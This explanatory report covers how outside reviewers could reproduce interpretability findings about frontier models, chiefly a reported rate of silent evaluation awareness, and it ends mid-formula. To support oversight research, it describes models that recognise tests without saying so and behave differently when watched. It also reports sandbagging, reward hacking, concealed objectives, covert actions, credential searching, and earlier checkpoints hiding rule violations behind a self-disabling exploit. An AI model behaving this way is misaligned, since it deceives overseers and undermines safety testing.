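# What an outside reviewer needs to reproduce an interpretability finding about a frontier model

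## Interpretability findings and what it means to reproduce one

Interpretability research studies the computation inside a trained AI model rather than the text the model produces. A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and then stay fixed. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint. The model passes input text through a stack of layers that multiply and add, then outputs more text. Most judgements about a model are based on that output, but AI developers now also publish findings about the steps in between, such as signs of deception, of a goal the model does not state, or of recognition that the conversation is a test.

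Researchers call this last property evaluation awareness, and it matters because safety testing assumes that a model behaves under test as it will in use. The easiest way to measure it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and count the mentions of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared this measure with direct questioning in two Anthropic models. When asked after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified test settings in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet its rate of spontaneous mentions was only 2.3%, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite these figures to argue that a falling rate of mentions does not show whether a model notices tests less often or has stopped writing down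 that it notices them. Distinguishing the two requires examining the model's internals, so a reviewer with black-box access, who sees only outputs, cannot check what the developer reports about them.

### Reading and changing activations

While a model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed. In the Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The activations at the line break already contain information about the rhyme, before the model has written any of the second line.

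Finding this in a list of numbers takes a tool. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from activations. To build one for "this is a test", a researcher collects activations on prompts that announce an evaluator and on matching prompts that announce a real user, averages each group, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{user}}$$

The score of a new activation $h$ is then $v \cdot h$. A high score means that $h$ lies towards the test group along $v$. Any other differences between the two sets of prompts also affect $v$, which causes many problems.

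A sparse autoencoder, also called a dictionary, is trained to approximate an activation as a sum of many fixed directions, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, in which most of the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers do not have to name the property they are looking for in advance. Each direction is a feature, and a person or another model gives it a short label after looking at the texts that activate it most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study how Opus 4.6 handled a sum whose answer is 491 when they rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. An "ends in 91" feature was active while the model was still reading the question, so the model had worked out the answer before it called the calculator. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the calculator's output, but the "ends in 91" feature had the stronger influence on the reply.

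Explainer models put activations into words. The kind that Anthropic uses, an activation verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study, takes in a single activation $h$ and writes a short description $V(h)$. There are no correct descriptions to train it on, so the developers add a second model, a reconstructor $R$, that tries to recover $h$ from $V(h)$. They train both models together to reduce the error $\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$. In the 2026 paper, the reconstructor recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. But training rewards recovery, so a description can score well and still be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer often invented details and less often themes, so they looked for themes that recur across several tokens.

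All of these tools only read. Steering intervenes: it adds a direction to the activations, or removes one, and the researcher watches what changes in the output. In the rhyme experiment the team took the verbalizer's description at the line break, changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor and called the difference between the results $\Delta$. They then replaced the activation $h$ at that one token with

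$$h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With enough strength "rabbit" disappeared and the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts worked and some came out garbled. Strength is a delicate setting in general. In experiments on the open models Olmo3 and Qwen3, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards the "evaluation" side made the models mention tests more often, by an amount that varied from model to model, and that large strengths produced empty or degenerate text.

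### The Mythos Preview finding, link by link

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model applies nearly all of this to the question of how often the model registers that it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic studied this in its automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator plays out scenarios with the model. It found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in some form in 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on the card, transcribes a chart that breaks down the 7.6%: 6.5% of all turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. The much-quoted comparison of 6.5% with 0.8% leaves out the overlap. When it is included, the internal method flagged 6.8% of turns and the text showed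 awareness in 1.1%.

A reviewer, the independent person or body asked to check the finding, can question each step between the audit and the claim.

Reproducing a finding begins with the transcripts it was measured on. An AI judge removed audits whose scenario or instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Anthropic does not say in its account of the measurement how many turns remained, so the denominator of its percentages is unknown. The results also depend on the unit counted. Of the conversation branches, 71.3% showed no unverbalized awareness of being tested, but a majority of whole investigations contained some, perhaps because certain investigations closed with a "debrief" that spoke openly about testing. Anthropic compared the audits with 465 transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions, about 2,700 turns, and found seven flagged turns, roughly 0.3%. That is a low false-alarm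 rate, but it applies only to coding. The audits feature blackmailable secrets, shutdowns and illegal markets, and Anthropic concedes that real conversations with such stakes might set off more false alarms.

A reviewer also needs the activations, which Anthropic took only at the punctuation mark that opens the model's turn. According to the card, the dictionary is about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, but no layer is given for the verbalizer. The card also describes the internal analyses as run on "a variety of different early versions" of the model, without identifying the checkpoint behind the 6.5%. The verbalizer was itself developed from an earlier version.

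The probe score is weaker evidence than many readers suppose. Anthropic built the probe from synthetic prompt pairs, with one prompt in each pair framed as a test, and found it "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's verdicts. The 6.5% figure comes from the verbalizer, though the third-party notes mistakenly credit it to probes. Anthropic used the probe to support individual cases, and printed four that the verbalizer flagged and that also fell in the top 5% of probe scores. In one, a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet market refuses to buy enriched uranium and reasons about nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's text describes a safety evaluation with a manipulative user.

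Another AI grader then decided whether the verbal description amounted to awareness, so the result depends on two successive model judgements. The ambiguous 9.4% is larger than the positive category, so a slightly more lenient grader could have more than doubled the reported rate. Anthropic's rule of thumb is to trust a concept that recurs across several tokens, but a count that reads each turn at its opening mark can make little use of that rule. The tools can also disagree. In a training episode in which the model deleted a test file, the verbalizer's text referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the dictionary had no matching feature. Anthropic sided with the verbalizer and suspected that its dictionary was too small. That may well be right, but the episode itself doesn't show which tool failed.

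To test the steering effect, Anthropic built three directions from contrasting prompts (being tested, being monitored, behaving differently when observed) and suppressed them at every layer. The suppression strength was a tenth of the typical size of an activation in the middle of the model, about the most it could use before outputs degraded. As controls it used directions with no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving versus a train leaving. Suppression reduced written mentions of testing and moderately increased misbehaviour. Most of the increase was in cooperation with human misuse. The effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The experiment used an early checkpoint and a slightly different set of scenarios. Its directions were also built the same way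 as the probe, which agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The evidence that awareness changes behaviour therefore comes from a different method than the evidence for how common awareness is.

In audits of Mythos Preview, the verbalizer's text refers to testing far more often than in coding sessions, and suppressing related directions makes some behaviour worse. Most readers draw a broader conclusion, that the model often knows it is being tested, keeps quiet about it and behaves better as a result. That conclusion depends on whether the verbalizer reports what the model represents or infers from an activation full of contrived detail that the scene is staged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle infer more than an activation encodes. They tested their method on Opus 4.6 by changing how test-like the inputs were, and its readings moved as predicted.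 The verbalizer flagged test awareness less often on real use than on evaluations, and less often, or no more often, when the team rewrote prompts to be realistic. Steering also raised and lowered the rate of flags. But on a blackmail scenario the verbalizer caught less awareness than the model had openly written, and the team warns against treating the rates as absolute, a caution that also applies to the 6.5% figure.

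No outside reproduction or direct rebuttal of the Mythos result has come to light. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy piece that the testing organisation Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, cites the 6.5% and 0.8% figures as a reason to give outside evaluators access to activations and steering, but it does not report checking them.

### Re-run, rebuild and independent test

"Reproducing" such a finding can mean three things, and they catch different errors.

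A re-run repeats the analysis with the same checkpoint, transcripts, verbalizer, grader instructions and steering directions. It catches mistakes in execution, which for Mythos Preview might include a filter that let through scenarios mentioning a test, a reading taken at the wrong token or a miscount. It also shows whether a result survives small changes in how the model runs. In one of Anthropic's own laboratory demonstrations, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when asked for an odd one under instructions that rewarded even ones, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the effect "appears non-replicable on the public API", the paid interface through which outsiders use the model. A re-run can also include a human check of the grader. For Opus 4.6, two authors marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them; the Mythos measurement has no such figure.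 A re-run cannot find a fault in the tools themselves, because the same verbalizer will produce the same false details again.

A rebuild repeats the analysis with tools made afresh, by the same general recipe but with new training runs, new contrast prompts or a new dictionary, which may not contain the same features as the old one. It shows whether a finding depends on one particular trained tool. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from outside Anthropic, used the company's released code to train two verbalizers on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude, and the study gave one verbalizer ordinary summaries and the other summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After full training, the two scored almost the same on the developer's main measure of quality, recovering 70% and 68% of the variance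 in activations. Yet 99.3% of the claims in the second one's descriptions were implausible, and even for the normally trained version the plausible share fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. The model was small and the training data thin, and Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 does much better, with 64% of its claims about themes holding up. Still, a reviewer who trained a second verbalizer for Mythos Preview and got 2% or 15% instead of 6.5% would have learned that the figure depends on the particular verbalizer, which re-running the original could not show.

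Reproducing a finding on a different model is weaker evidence than reproducing it on the original, because it tests the method but not the claim about the original model. For example, Anthropic's 2026 paper reported a "global workspace", a kind of shared working memory, inside its models. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model for an invited commentary, and in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* he accepts the key claims. The newsletter *Anthropic’s Global Workvibes Theory* relays an objection from the critic Erik Hoel that Anthropic's released code shows no clear workspace structure on open models. Because both results concern open models, neither can settle whether Claude has a global workspace.

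An independent test, which examines the same claim by another method, is the grade of reproduction that catches a wrong interpretation. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested the usual probe for evaluation awareness, trained to distinguish exam questions from ordinary chat messages, on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The probe labelled 98.8% of the exam questions as evaluation and none of the chat messages. But when she rewrote chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, keeping their content, it labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. It also missed every test item phrased as casual conversation, because it had learned to detect the format of an exam. When she trained a new probe on data in which format and purpose varied separately, the false alarms fell to 7.2%.

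Re-running the original probe would have confirmed the 98.8%. Rebuilding it by the same recipe very likely would have too, since Devbunova found the error at between 94% and 95% in every layer she reported. Only a test that separated format from purpose could expose the error. Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness, and her evidence covers one small model, but the lesson applies to any probe built by contrast, including the directions that Anthropic steered with.

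Independent tests are limited because somebody has to know the right answer. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where the answer was known. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their replies whenever they believe they are under evaluation. They then trained the model to stop writing any reasoning about tests, so that the sign served as a label for unstated recognition of a test. The team asked whether interpretability tools given no information about the sign's meaning could predict it from activations computed before it appeared. They tried ten probes, 22 readings from the Jacobian Lens (a method that translates activations into likely words), and Activation Oracles, which are explainer models that answer direct questions about an activation. None recovered the label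 reliably.

That is a bad result for the whole class of tools, but it does not refute the Mythos figure. The team did not test Anthropic's verbalizer, which learns by a different method. Their artificial model also responded mainly to exam questions. Without special instructions, it showed the sign on 90.8% of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on none from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests closer to what Anthropic's audits contain. Other comparisons also cast doubt on these tools. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compared several methods of verbalizing activations on tasks that included evaluation awareness, and found that no method was consistent across tasks, either with itself or with the others.

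A reviewer could do part of an independent test of Mythos Preview without activations, by rewriting the audit scenarios to look more like real use, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. If silent recognition of tests is reducing misbehaviour, the model should behave worse on the rewritten scenarios. An unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because the model might still have recognised the scenarios as tests, and checking that would require the verbalizer or something better.

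## Access to the model's internals

To rewrite audit scenarios, a reviewer only needs to be able to send Mythos Preview text and read its replies. Almost every other check on the finding requires more access. Access consists of separate operations, each bearing on a different part of the finding, though people often discuss it as one thing that a developer grants or refuses.

### From sampling to holding the weights

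Sampling is the shallowest operation, in which the reviewer sends a prompt and reads what the model writes back. It requires more access than an ordinary chat window provides. Anthropic counted mentions of testing in both the model's replies and the reasoning before them, so a reviewer who sees only a summary of the reasoning cannot check the finding that Mythos Preview put its awareness of testing into words in 1.1% of turns. The reviewer also needs to be able to write the system prompt (the standing instructions that open a conversation) and resume a conversation from any point. Elsewhere in its system card, Anthropic took coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, cut each transcript just before that action and sampled new continuations to measure how often the model acted destructively.

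With only sampling access and the list of flagged scenarios, a reviewer could investigate whether silent awareness improves the model's behaviour. Anthropic saw especially high rates of silent awareness in scenarios that threatened the model with shutdown, gave it wide autonomy when the stakes were high, or let it come across unethical information during a routine task. If silent awareness were improving the model's behaviour, one would expect better alignment scores on those scenarios, but they showed no obvious difference from the rest. This is only weak evidence against an effect because the scenarios also differ in difficulty, so the reviewer could compare the flagged scenarios with others of similar severity.

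Editing the model's written reasoning is a slightly deeper form of access. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed remarks about being evaluated from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and the rate at which o3 took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the two experiments began from different sets of runs. These results are fairly direct evidence that awareness of being evaluated changes behaviour in a model that writes that awareness down. The method cannot be used on the 6.5% of turns in which Mythos Preview wrote nothing about tests, because there is nothing to remove.

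For those turns the reviewer has to read activations, and the interface has to let them specify the layer and the token. Anthropic's verbalizer learned to describe activations from a particular layer. The same property may lie in a different direction at another layer, so the verbalizer could produce fluent but meaningless text about activations from there. For a re-run, the interface can return only the verbalizer's description or, for the probe, a single score $v \cdot h$ per token, without exposing the raw activations. For a rebuild, the reviewer needs activations in bulk or a way to run training code where they are stored. One of the developer's main worries at this step is that raw activations might reveal details of the model's design.

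To reproduce a steering experiment, a reviewer needs an interface that can change the model's activations as well as read them. Anthropic applied its suppression at every layer at once, so an interface that allows changes at only one layer at a time is not enough to repeat the experiment. The interface should also accept directions the reviewer supplies, because a sceptical reviewer will want to choose different controls from Anthropic's.

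The reviewer also needs control over the sign and strength of the change, as another experiment in the card shows. Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched the computer's memory for them. Anthropic found a feature it labelled "unsafe and risky code" and steered with it. When the team subtracted the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means and never considered the memory search. When the team added a moderate amount, the search also became rarer, but because the model stopped and refused. In other settings, moderate steering made misbehaviour more common and only stronger steering brought refusals. A reviewer limited to one fixed setting would see only one of these effects and could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

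A gradient measures how much an output would change if an internal number changed slightly. For a feature with activation $f_i$ and an output score $y$, a common estimate of the feature's contribution is

$$a_i \approx f_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

and one backward pass through the model gives this for every feature at once. Anthropic used gradient attributions in some of its case studies to pick out features that influenced the output. Neither the 6.5% figure nor the steering experiment depends on them. A reviewer without gradients could suppress features one at a time and watch the output. That takes much more compute, though it measures the effect directly where a gradient only approximates it.

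Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, which changes its weights. Anthropic made its verbalizer this way, with reconstruction error as the objective, so a reviewer who wants to rebuild it must be able to fine-tune with a custom objective. Standard training on example conversations is not enough. The reviewer could also use fine-tuning to run an independent test, by training a copy of the disputed checkpoint to mark its replies whenever it classifies a conversation as a test, as Donnelly and colleagues did with an open model, and then checking whether Anthropic's verbalizer predicts the mark. The result would describe an altered copy, but it would provide a case with a known answer, which the dispute currently lacks.

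Holding the weights adds little if a reviewer can already run any process on the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which the auditor can do this but cannot copy the model's parameters. The paper's table of techniques shows that this access permits everything full white-box access does, including gradient-based attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning, except copying the parameters.

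For Mythos Preview, an interface that reads and writes activations on the right checkpoint is enough to reproduce the turn counts, probe scores, dictionary readings and steering. Rebuilding the tools also requires the ability to run training jobs alongside the model. If the weights stay where they are, the reviewer must trust whoever runs the interface to have loaded the right model. The reviewer also needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning the code, documentation, data and internal results that surround a model. For example, the reviewer could not reproduce the 6.5% figure without the grader's instructions, even with full access to activations.

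### Which checkpoint

The results of all these operations apply to whichever checkpoint is running. The system card mentions early versions, which were used for the verbalizer and the steering; a snapshot from post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), which supplied the activations for the dictionary; the base model before post-training; and the final model. Some of these may be the same checkpoint.

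The differences between versions matter because the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic describes two coding sessions in which the model did something it should not have done, represented it internally as a violation, and then covered it up. In one, it wrote an exploit that disabled itself after running. Both sessions came from earlier versions, and Anthropic says it has not seen this behaviour in the final one. A reviewer with only the final model could fail to find the behaviour and wrongly conclude that Anthropic had misread its transcripts.

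Interpretability tools built for one checkpoint may not work on another either. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a feature that encourages a behaviour in one checkpoint may do something else in a later one. If a reviewer applies a feature dictionary to a different checkpoint, it will still produce labels, but the reviewer can't tell from the labels alone whether they are still accurate.

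To recount the disputed 6.5%, the reviewer needs the exact checkpoint that produced it, without the filters used in public deployment. Developers often run separate classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies, and such a classifier might well stop the darknet scenario with the enriched uranium before the model could answer. Most of the misbehaviour that steering brought out in Mythos Preview was cooperation with human misuse, so active filters could hide the disputed effect. Switching off a classifier doesn't change the model's weights, but a "helpful-only" model, which developers produce without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, is a different checkpoint. The reviewer can use it to see what refusal training conceals, but not to recount the 6.5%.

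Earlier training checkpoints help explain where a behaviour came from. Anthropic used both the base model and the final model to resample transcripts with misaligned actions. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour increased most during post-training, while concealment and destructive actions decreased modestly. A reviewer could apply the same idea to evaluation awareness. If the rate of awareness detected by the verbalizer stayed level across checkpoints while written mentions of tests fell, that would suggest that training had taught the model to stop writing about tests. If both fell together, the model was probably noticing fewer tests. The comparison only works if the verbalizer is equally reliable on each checkpoint, which the reviewer would have to check first.

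A cryptographic hash can identify the exact checkpoint a finding is about. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one weight gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to find a second file with the same hash or to recover a model from its hash, so a developer can publish the hash with a finding without revealing the weights. If a dispute arises later, a reviewer with access to the file can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If Anthropic had published a hash, an outsider could identify the checkpoint it called "an early version".

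Converting a model's weights to a lower precision to save memory and compute changes the file's hash, even if the model behaves almost identically. The developer should therefore hash the file used in the experiment and record any conversion. A matching hash doesn't prove that the file produced the published result, so the reviewer also needs logs from the original run. If the reviewer works through an interface and can't access the file, someone they trust has to compute the hash on site, or secure hardware has to supply an attestation.

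None of this helps if the developer has deleted the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication depends on "stable" access, which lets outsiders keep using a model after newer versions replace it. They add that stable access makes it harder for developers to disclose only their best runs. Losing a model is a real risk because new releases come quickly. By June 2026, Anthropic had published a system card for Mythos 5, which again reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model does not always put into words. Its measurements are more detailed and may well be better, but they concern a different model and cannot settle a dispute about Mythos Preview. The developer should keep the old checkpoint's weights along with its verbalizer, its dictionary and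 the software that ran it, since tools for Mythos 5 may not work with it.

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues wrote about outside tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, but theirs is the most detailed public attempt to say what "access" should include. They define three Access Levels, each covering access to the model, information about it and time to work. AL1 is a generous form of black-box access with basic information. It includes raw reasoning, checkpoints from training, helpful-only variants and the power to switch off classifiers, for at least 20 business days. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control of the sampling settings, classifier responses, log-probabilities (the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens) and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own evaluations. AL3 adds full access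 to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, the developer's full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days of access.

| Operation | Part of the Mythos Preview finding that it can check | Lowest level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, with raw reasoning | Written mentions of testing; misbehaviour scores | AL1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | None directly; an independent test with a known answer | AL2 |
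| Reading activations | The 6.5%; probe scores; dictionary features | AL3 |
| Steering | Whether awareness affects behaviour | AL3 |
| Gradients | Which features influenced an output, in some case studies | AL3 |
| Fine-tuning with a custom objective | Whether a new verbalizer gives the same rate | AL3 |
| A copy of the weights | Nothing further | Not listed |

The levels help clarify a vague term in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, which they regard as the minimum under the Code; AL2 to the state of the art; and AL3 to the more innovative methods. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation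 and that they worked from public information about what developers have allowed.

Charnock and colleagues' access levels are an awkward fit for a dispute about activations. Their general classification puts observing activations under grey-box access, which is also how they describe AL2, but their AL2 list doesn't include activations. To recount the 6.5%, the reviewer would have to request AL3, the most experimental level, and would have little use for other things in it, such as filter thresholds and safety training data. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers can mix levels, and that seems sensible for an interpretability finding, with AL3 access to the model's activations and a lower level of access to its safeguards.

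Apollo Research argues that external evaluators should receive access functionally equivalent to what the developer's internal evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. For Mythos Preview, that means activations and an endpoint with the same evaluation-awareness steering that Anthropic used. Apollo Research points out that the Code already lists activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the log-probabilities), where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators. It wants European guidelines to clarify what counts as state-of-the-art access, which it thinks includes white-box access.

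Charnock and colleagues had classified white-box access as beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. They wrote in January 2026, before that year's pilots on developers' premises. They looked at what outsiders had received so far, while Apollo Research looks at what insiders already do. Apollo evaluates models for developers, so it would benefit from its own proposal, but its comparison fits a disputed finding better. A developer that publishes a number from its activations has shown that the method is ready for use, and there seems to be little reason to treat checking the number as more experimental than producing it.

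Parity gives the reviewer the access the developer used, which is what a re-run needs. But a rebuild or an independent test may need things the developer never tried, such as a custom fine-tuning run or steering at strengths the developer skipped, and a parity rule doesn't entitle the reviewer to those.

### Evidence that deeper access finds more

In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was drafting the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Researchers have since tested a related question, whether access to a model's internals helps, through auditing games. In these games, one group plants a hidden property in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

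In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount the result of an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model's hidden objective was to exploit its reward process, and it had been trained to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and human teams cannot replay a game once they know the answer.

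*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator so that the game can run thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or slanting policy discussions towards Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The team then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a more robust method. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran this 16 times per model in each of 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat only and the others with an added tool.

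The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tools were black-box. Success rose to 58.0% with a tool in which an auxiliary model wrote many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that gave similar help with two other prompting techniques raised it to 53.2% and 51.6%. The five white-box tools did worse. On average, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but scored 3 to 4 percentage points below chat alone on the models with the more robust training against confession. Steering the model towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because steered models often falsely confessed to faults and the investigator followed the false leads.

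This evidence weakens the case for white-box access as a general remedy. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models only against prompts designed to extract confessions, never against the interpretability tools, yet the tools still lost their advantage. This counts against Apollo Research's argument that activations give a signal that is harder to suppress through training than outputs. The investigator may be partly responsible, since it failed to use relevant evidence that several tools surfaced. On a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, the dictionary showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator or better tools might do better. The models are also artificial, with one planted behaviour each, and nearly all of the results come from a single base model.

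Human auditors have also had trouble using model internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team under time pressure had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The team classified one model correctly at first, and two when it could also train the models. The sandbagging models had evaded black-box detection by imitating weaker models. Probes on activations looked promising, but the auditors had difficulty reading, calibrating and validating them, and did not trust the results.

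These games measure discovery, whereas a reviewer checks a finding that is already published. The investigators in *AuditBench* had to find the right hypothesis among an enormous range of possibilities. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this was the hard part, and that checking whether evidence supports a given hypothesis was easy. A reviewer of the Mythos finding already knows which property to look for, at which token and with which tool, so the failure to explore that limited the AI investigator matters much less.

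The type of claim matters even more. Every behaviour in *AuditBench* eventually shows in what the model writes, which is why good prompting can find it. The claim that Mythos Preview recognised a test in 6.5% of turns without saying so concerns turns whose text shows no sign of that recognition, so even much better black-box tools could not reproduce the count. But for a claim such as "the model defers to users who are wrong", a reviewer might reasonably skip the activations and spend the effort on prompts.

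However, *AuditBench* doesn't show that this particular claim would be easy to check. Investigators there could test a suspicion by prompting the model and watching for the behaviour. Silent awareness can't be confirmed that way, so the reviewer has to rely on the tools themselves, and the sandbagging game showed how quickly people can lose confidence in those. A reviewer who knows what to look for can also more easily see it where it isn't. Honesty steering produced false confessions, and the Mythos experiment may have a similar problem, since steering a model towards talk of tests may produce that talk whether or not the model had recognised anything.

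### Studying an open model instead

If a developer refuses access, a reviewer might study an open model that behaves in a similar way and argue by analogy. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how far such analogies hold. The team, at Meta, compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each question they measured how strongly a model leaned towards one answer:

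$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) = z \cdot v$$

Here $z$ is the model's last layer of activations and $v$ is the direction that separates "yes" from "no". Then they deleted one sentence from the prompt and measured the change:

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \|\Delta z\| \, \|v\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change in activations and the answer direction. Two models that agree on $\ell$ agree about the answers. If they also agree on $\Delta \ell$, they rely on the same sentences.

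The team measured agreement between models by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's results that can be predicted from the other's. The median for pairs of models was 0.718 on answers but 0.451 on sentences. When the team deleted single words instead, agreement on what mattered fell to 0.168. For comparison, one model resampled against itself scored at least 0.913, and randomly shuffled data scored 0.175. Among the open models, whose internals the team could access, agreement was 0.843 on how much deleting a sentence changed the activations, but 0.201 on the direction of that change relative to the answer.

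A reviewer also can't infer from similar attention patterns that two models work the same way. Attention patterns show which earlier words a model draws on at each step. They were very similar across the open models, with a median of 0.904, but one model's patterns predicted almost nothing about which sentences affected another model's answer (0.002).

Chlenski and colleagues qualify their main result by noting that much of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement on answers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, about level with agreement on sentences. So the gap between the two scores partly reflects easy agreement on answers, though agreement on sentences was only moderate however they divided the data.

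A substitute model also works better on some questions than on others. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o. When one sentence in the passage strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. On the other two-thirds of questions, it did so 47% of the time.

This evidence bears on the Mythos finding only indirectly. The team tested multiple-choice classification, not steering directions or dictionary features. They left out Claude models because Anthropic does not give users log-probabilities, so a reviewer cannot measure how well an open model would substitute for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could allow that measurement by providing log-probabilities, which are part of AL2, but a good score would still only cover how the two models choose between fixed answers.

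## The original dictionaries, probes and explainer models

A reviewer with the right checkpoint can get Mythos Preview's activations, but Anthropic analyzed them with tools that are not part of the checkpoint. Without those tools, the reviewer can only make new ones. A new probe made from the same data will be nearly identical to the original, but a new dictionary may share fewer than half of its features with the original.

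### Probes and steering directions

A probe is the easiest tool to share. It is one direction $v$ and a rule that flags an activation $h$ when $v \cdot h > t$. To rerun it, a reviewer needs $v$, the threshold $t$, the layer and token position at which to read $h$, and any rescaling applied to $h$ before scoring. Mistakes in these settings cause no error, because a direction made for one layer still produces a score at another. The system card gives neither the layer nor the token position for Anthropic's evaluation-awareness probe. A reviewer who had only $v$ would have to guess both and check the guesses against the four examples that Anthropic printed.

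Anthropic treated a probe score as high if it fell in the top 5%. Every set of transcripts has a top 5%, even a set with no tests in it, so the reviewer needs either the numerical cut-off or the transcripts that Anthropic ranked. When monitoring the model during training, Anthropic flagged a transcript if a dictionary feature reached the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, so the reviewer also needs that set to tell which transcripts should have been flagged.

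A reviewer can re-run the probe without its training pairs but needs them to judge what it measures. One prompt in each of Anthropic's pairs announces a test, so the probe's direction $v$ may partly track the wording of such announcements. Anthropic had filtered those announcements out of the audits, so the probe was used to detect something its training examples did not contain. That might explain why it agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. With the pairs and the checkpoint, the reviewer can also recompute $v$ almost exactly, because it is the difference between two averages and involves no randomness.

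Steering needs a direction for every layer. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness, it changed the activations at each layer $\ell$ by

$$h_\ell \rightarrow h_\ell - 0.1 \, c \, v_\ell$$

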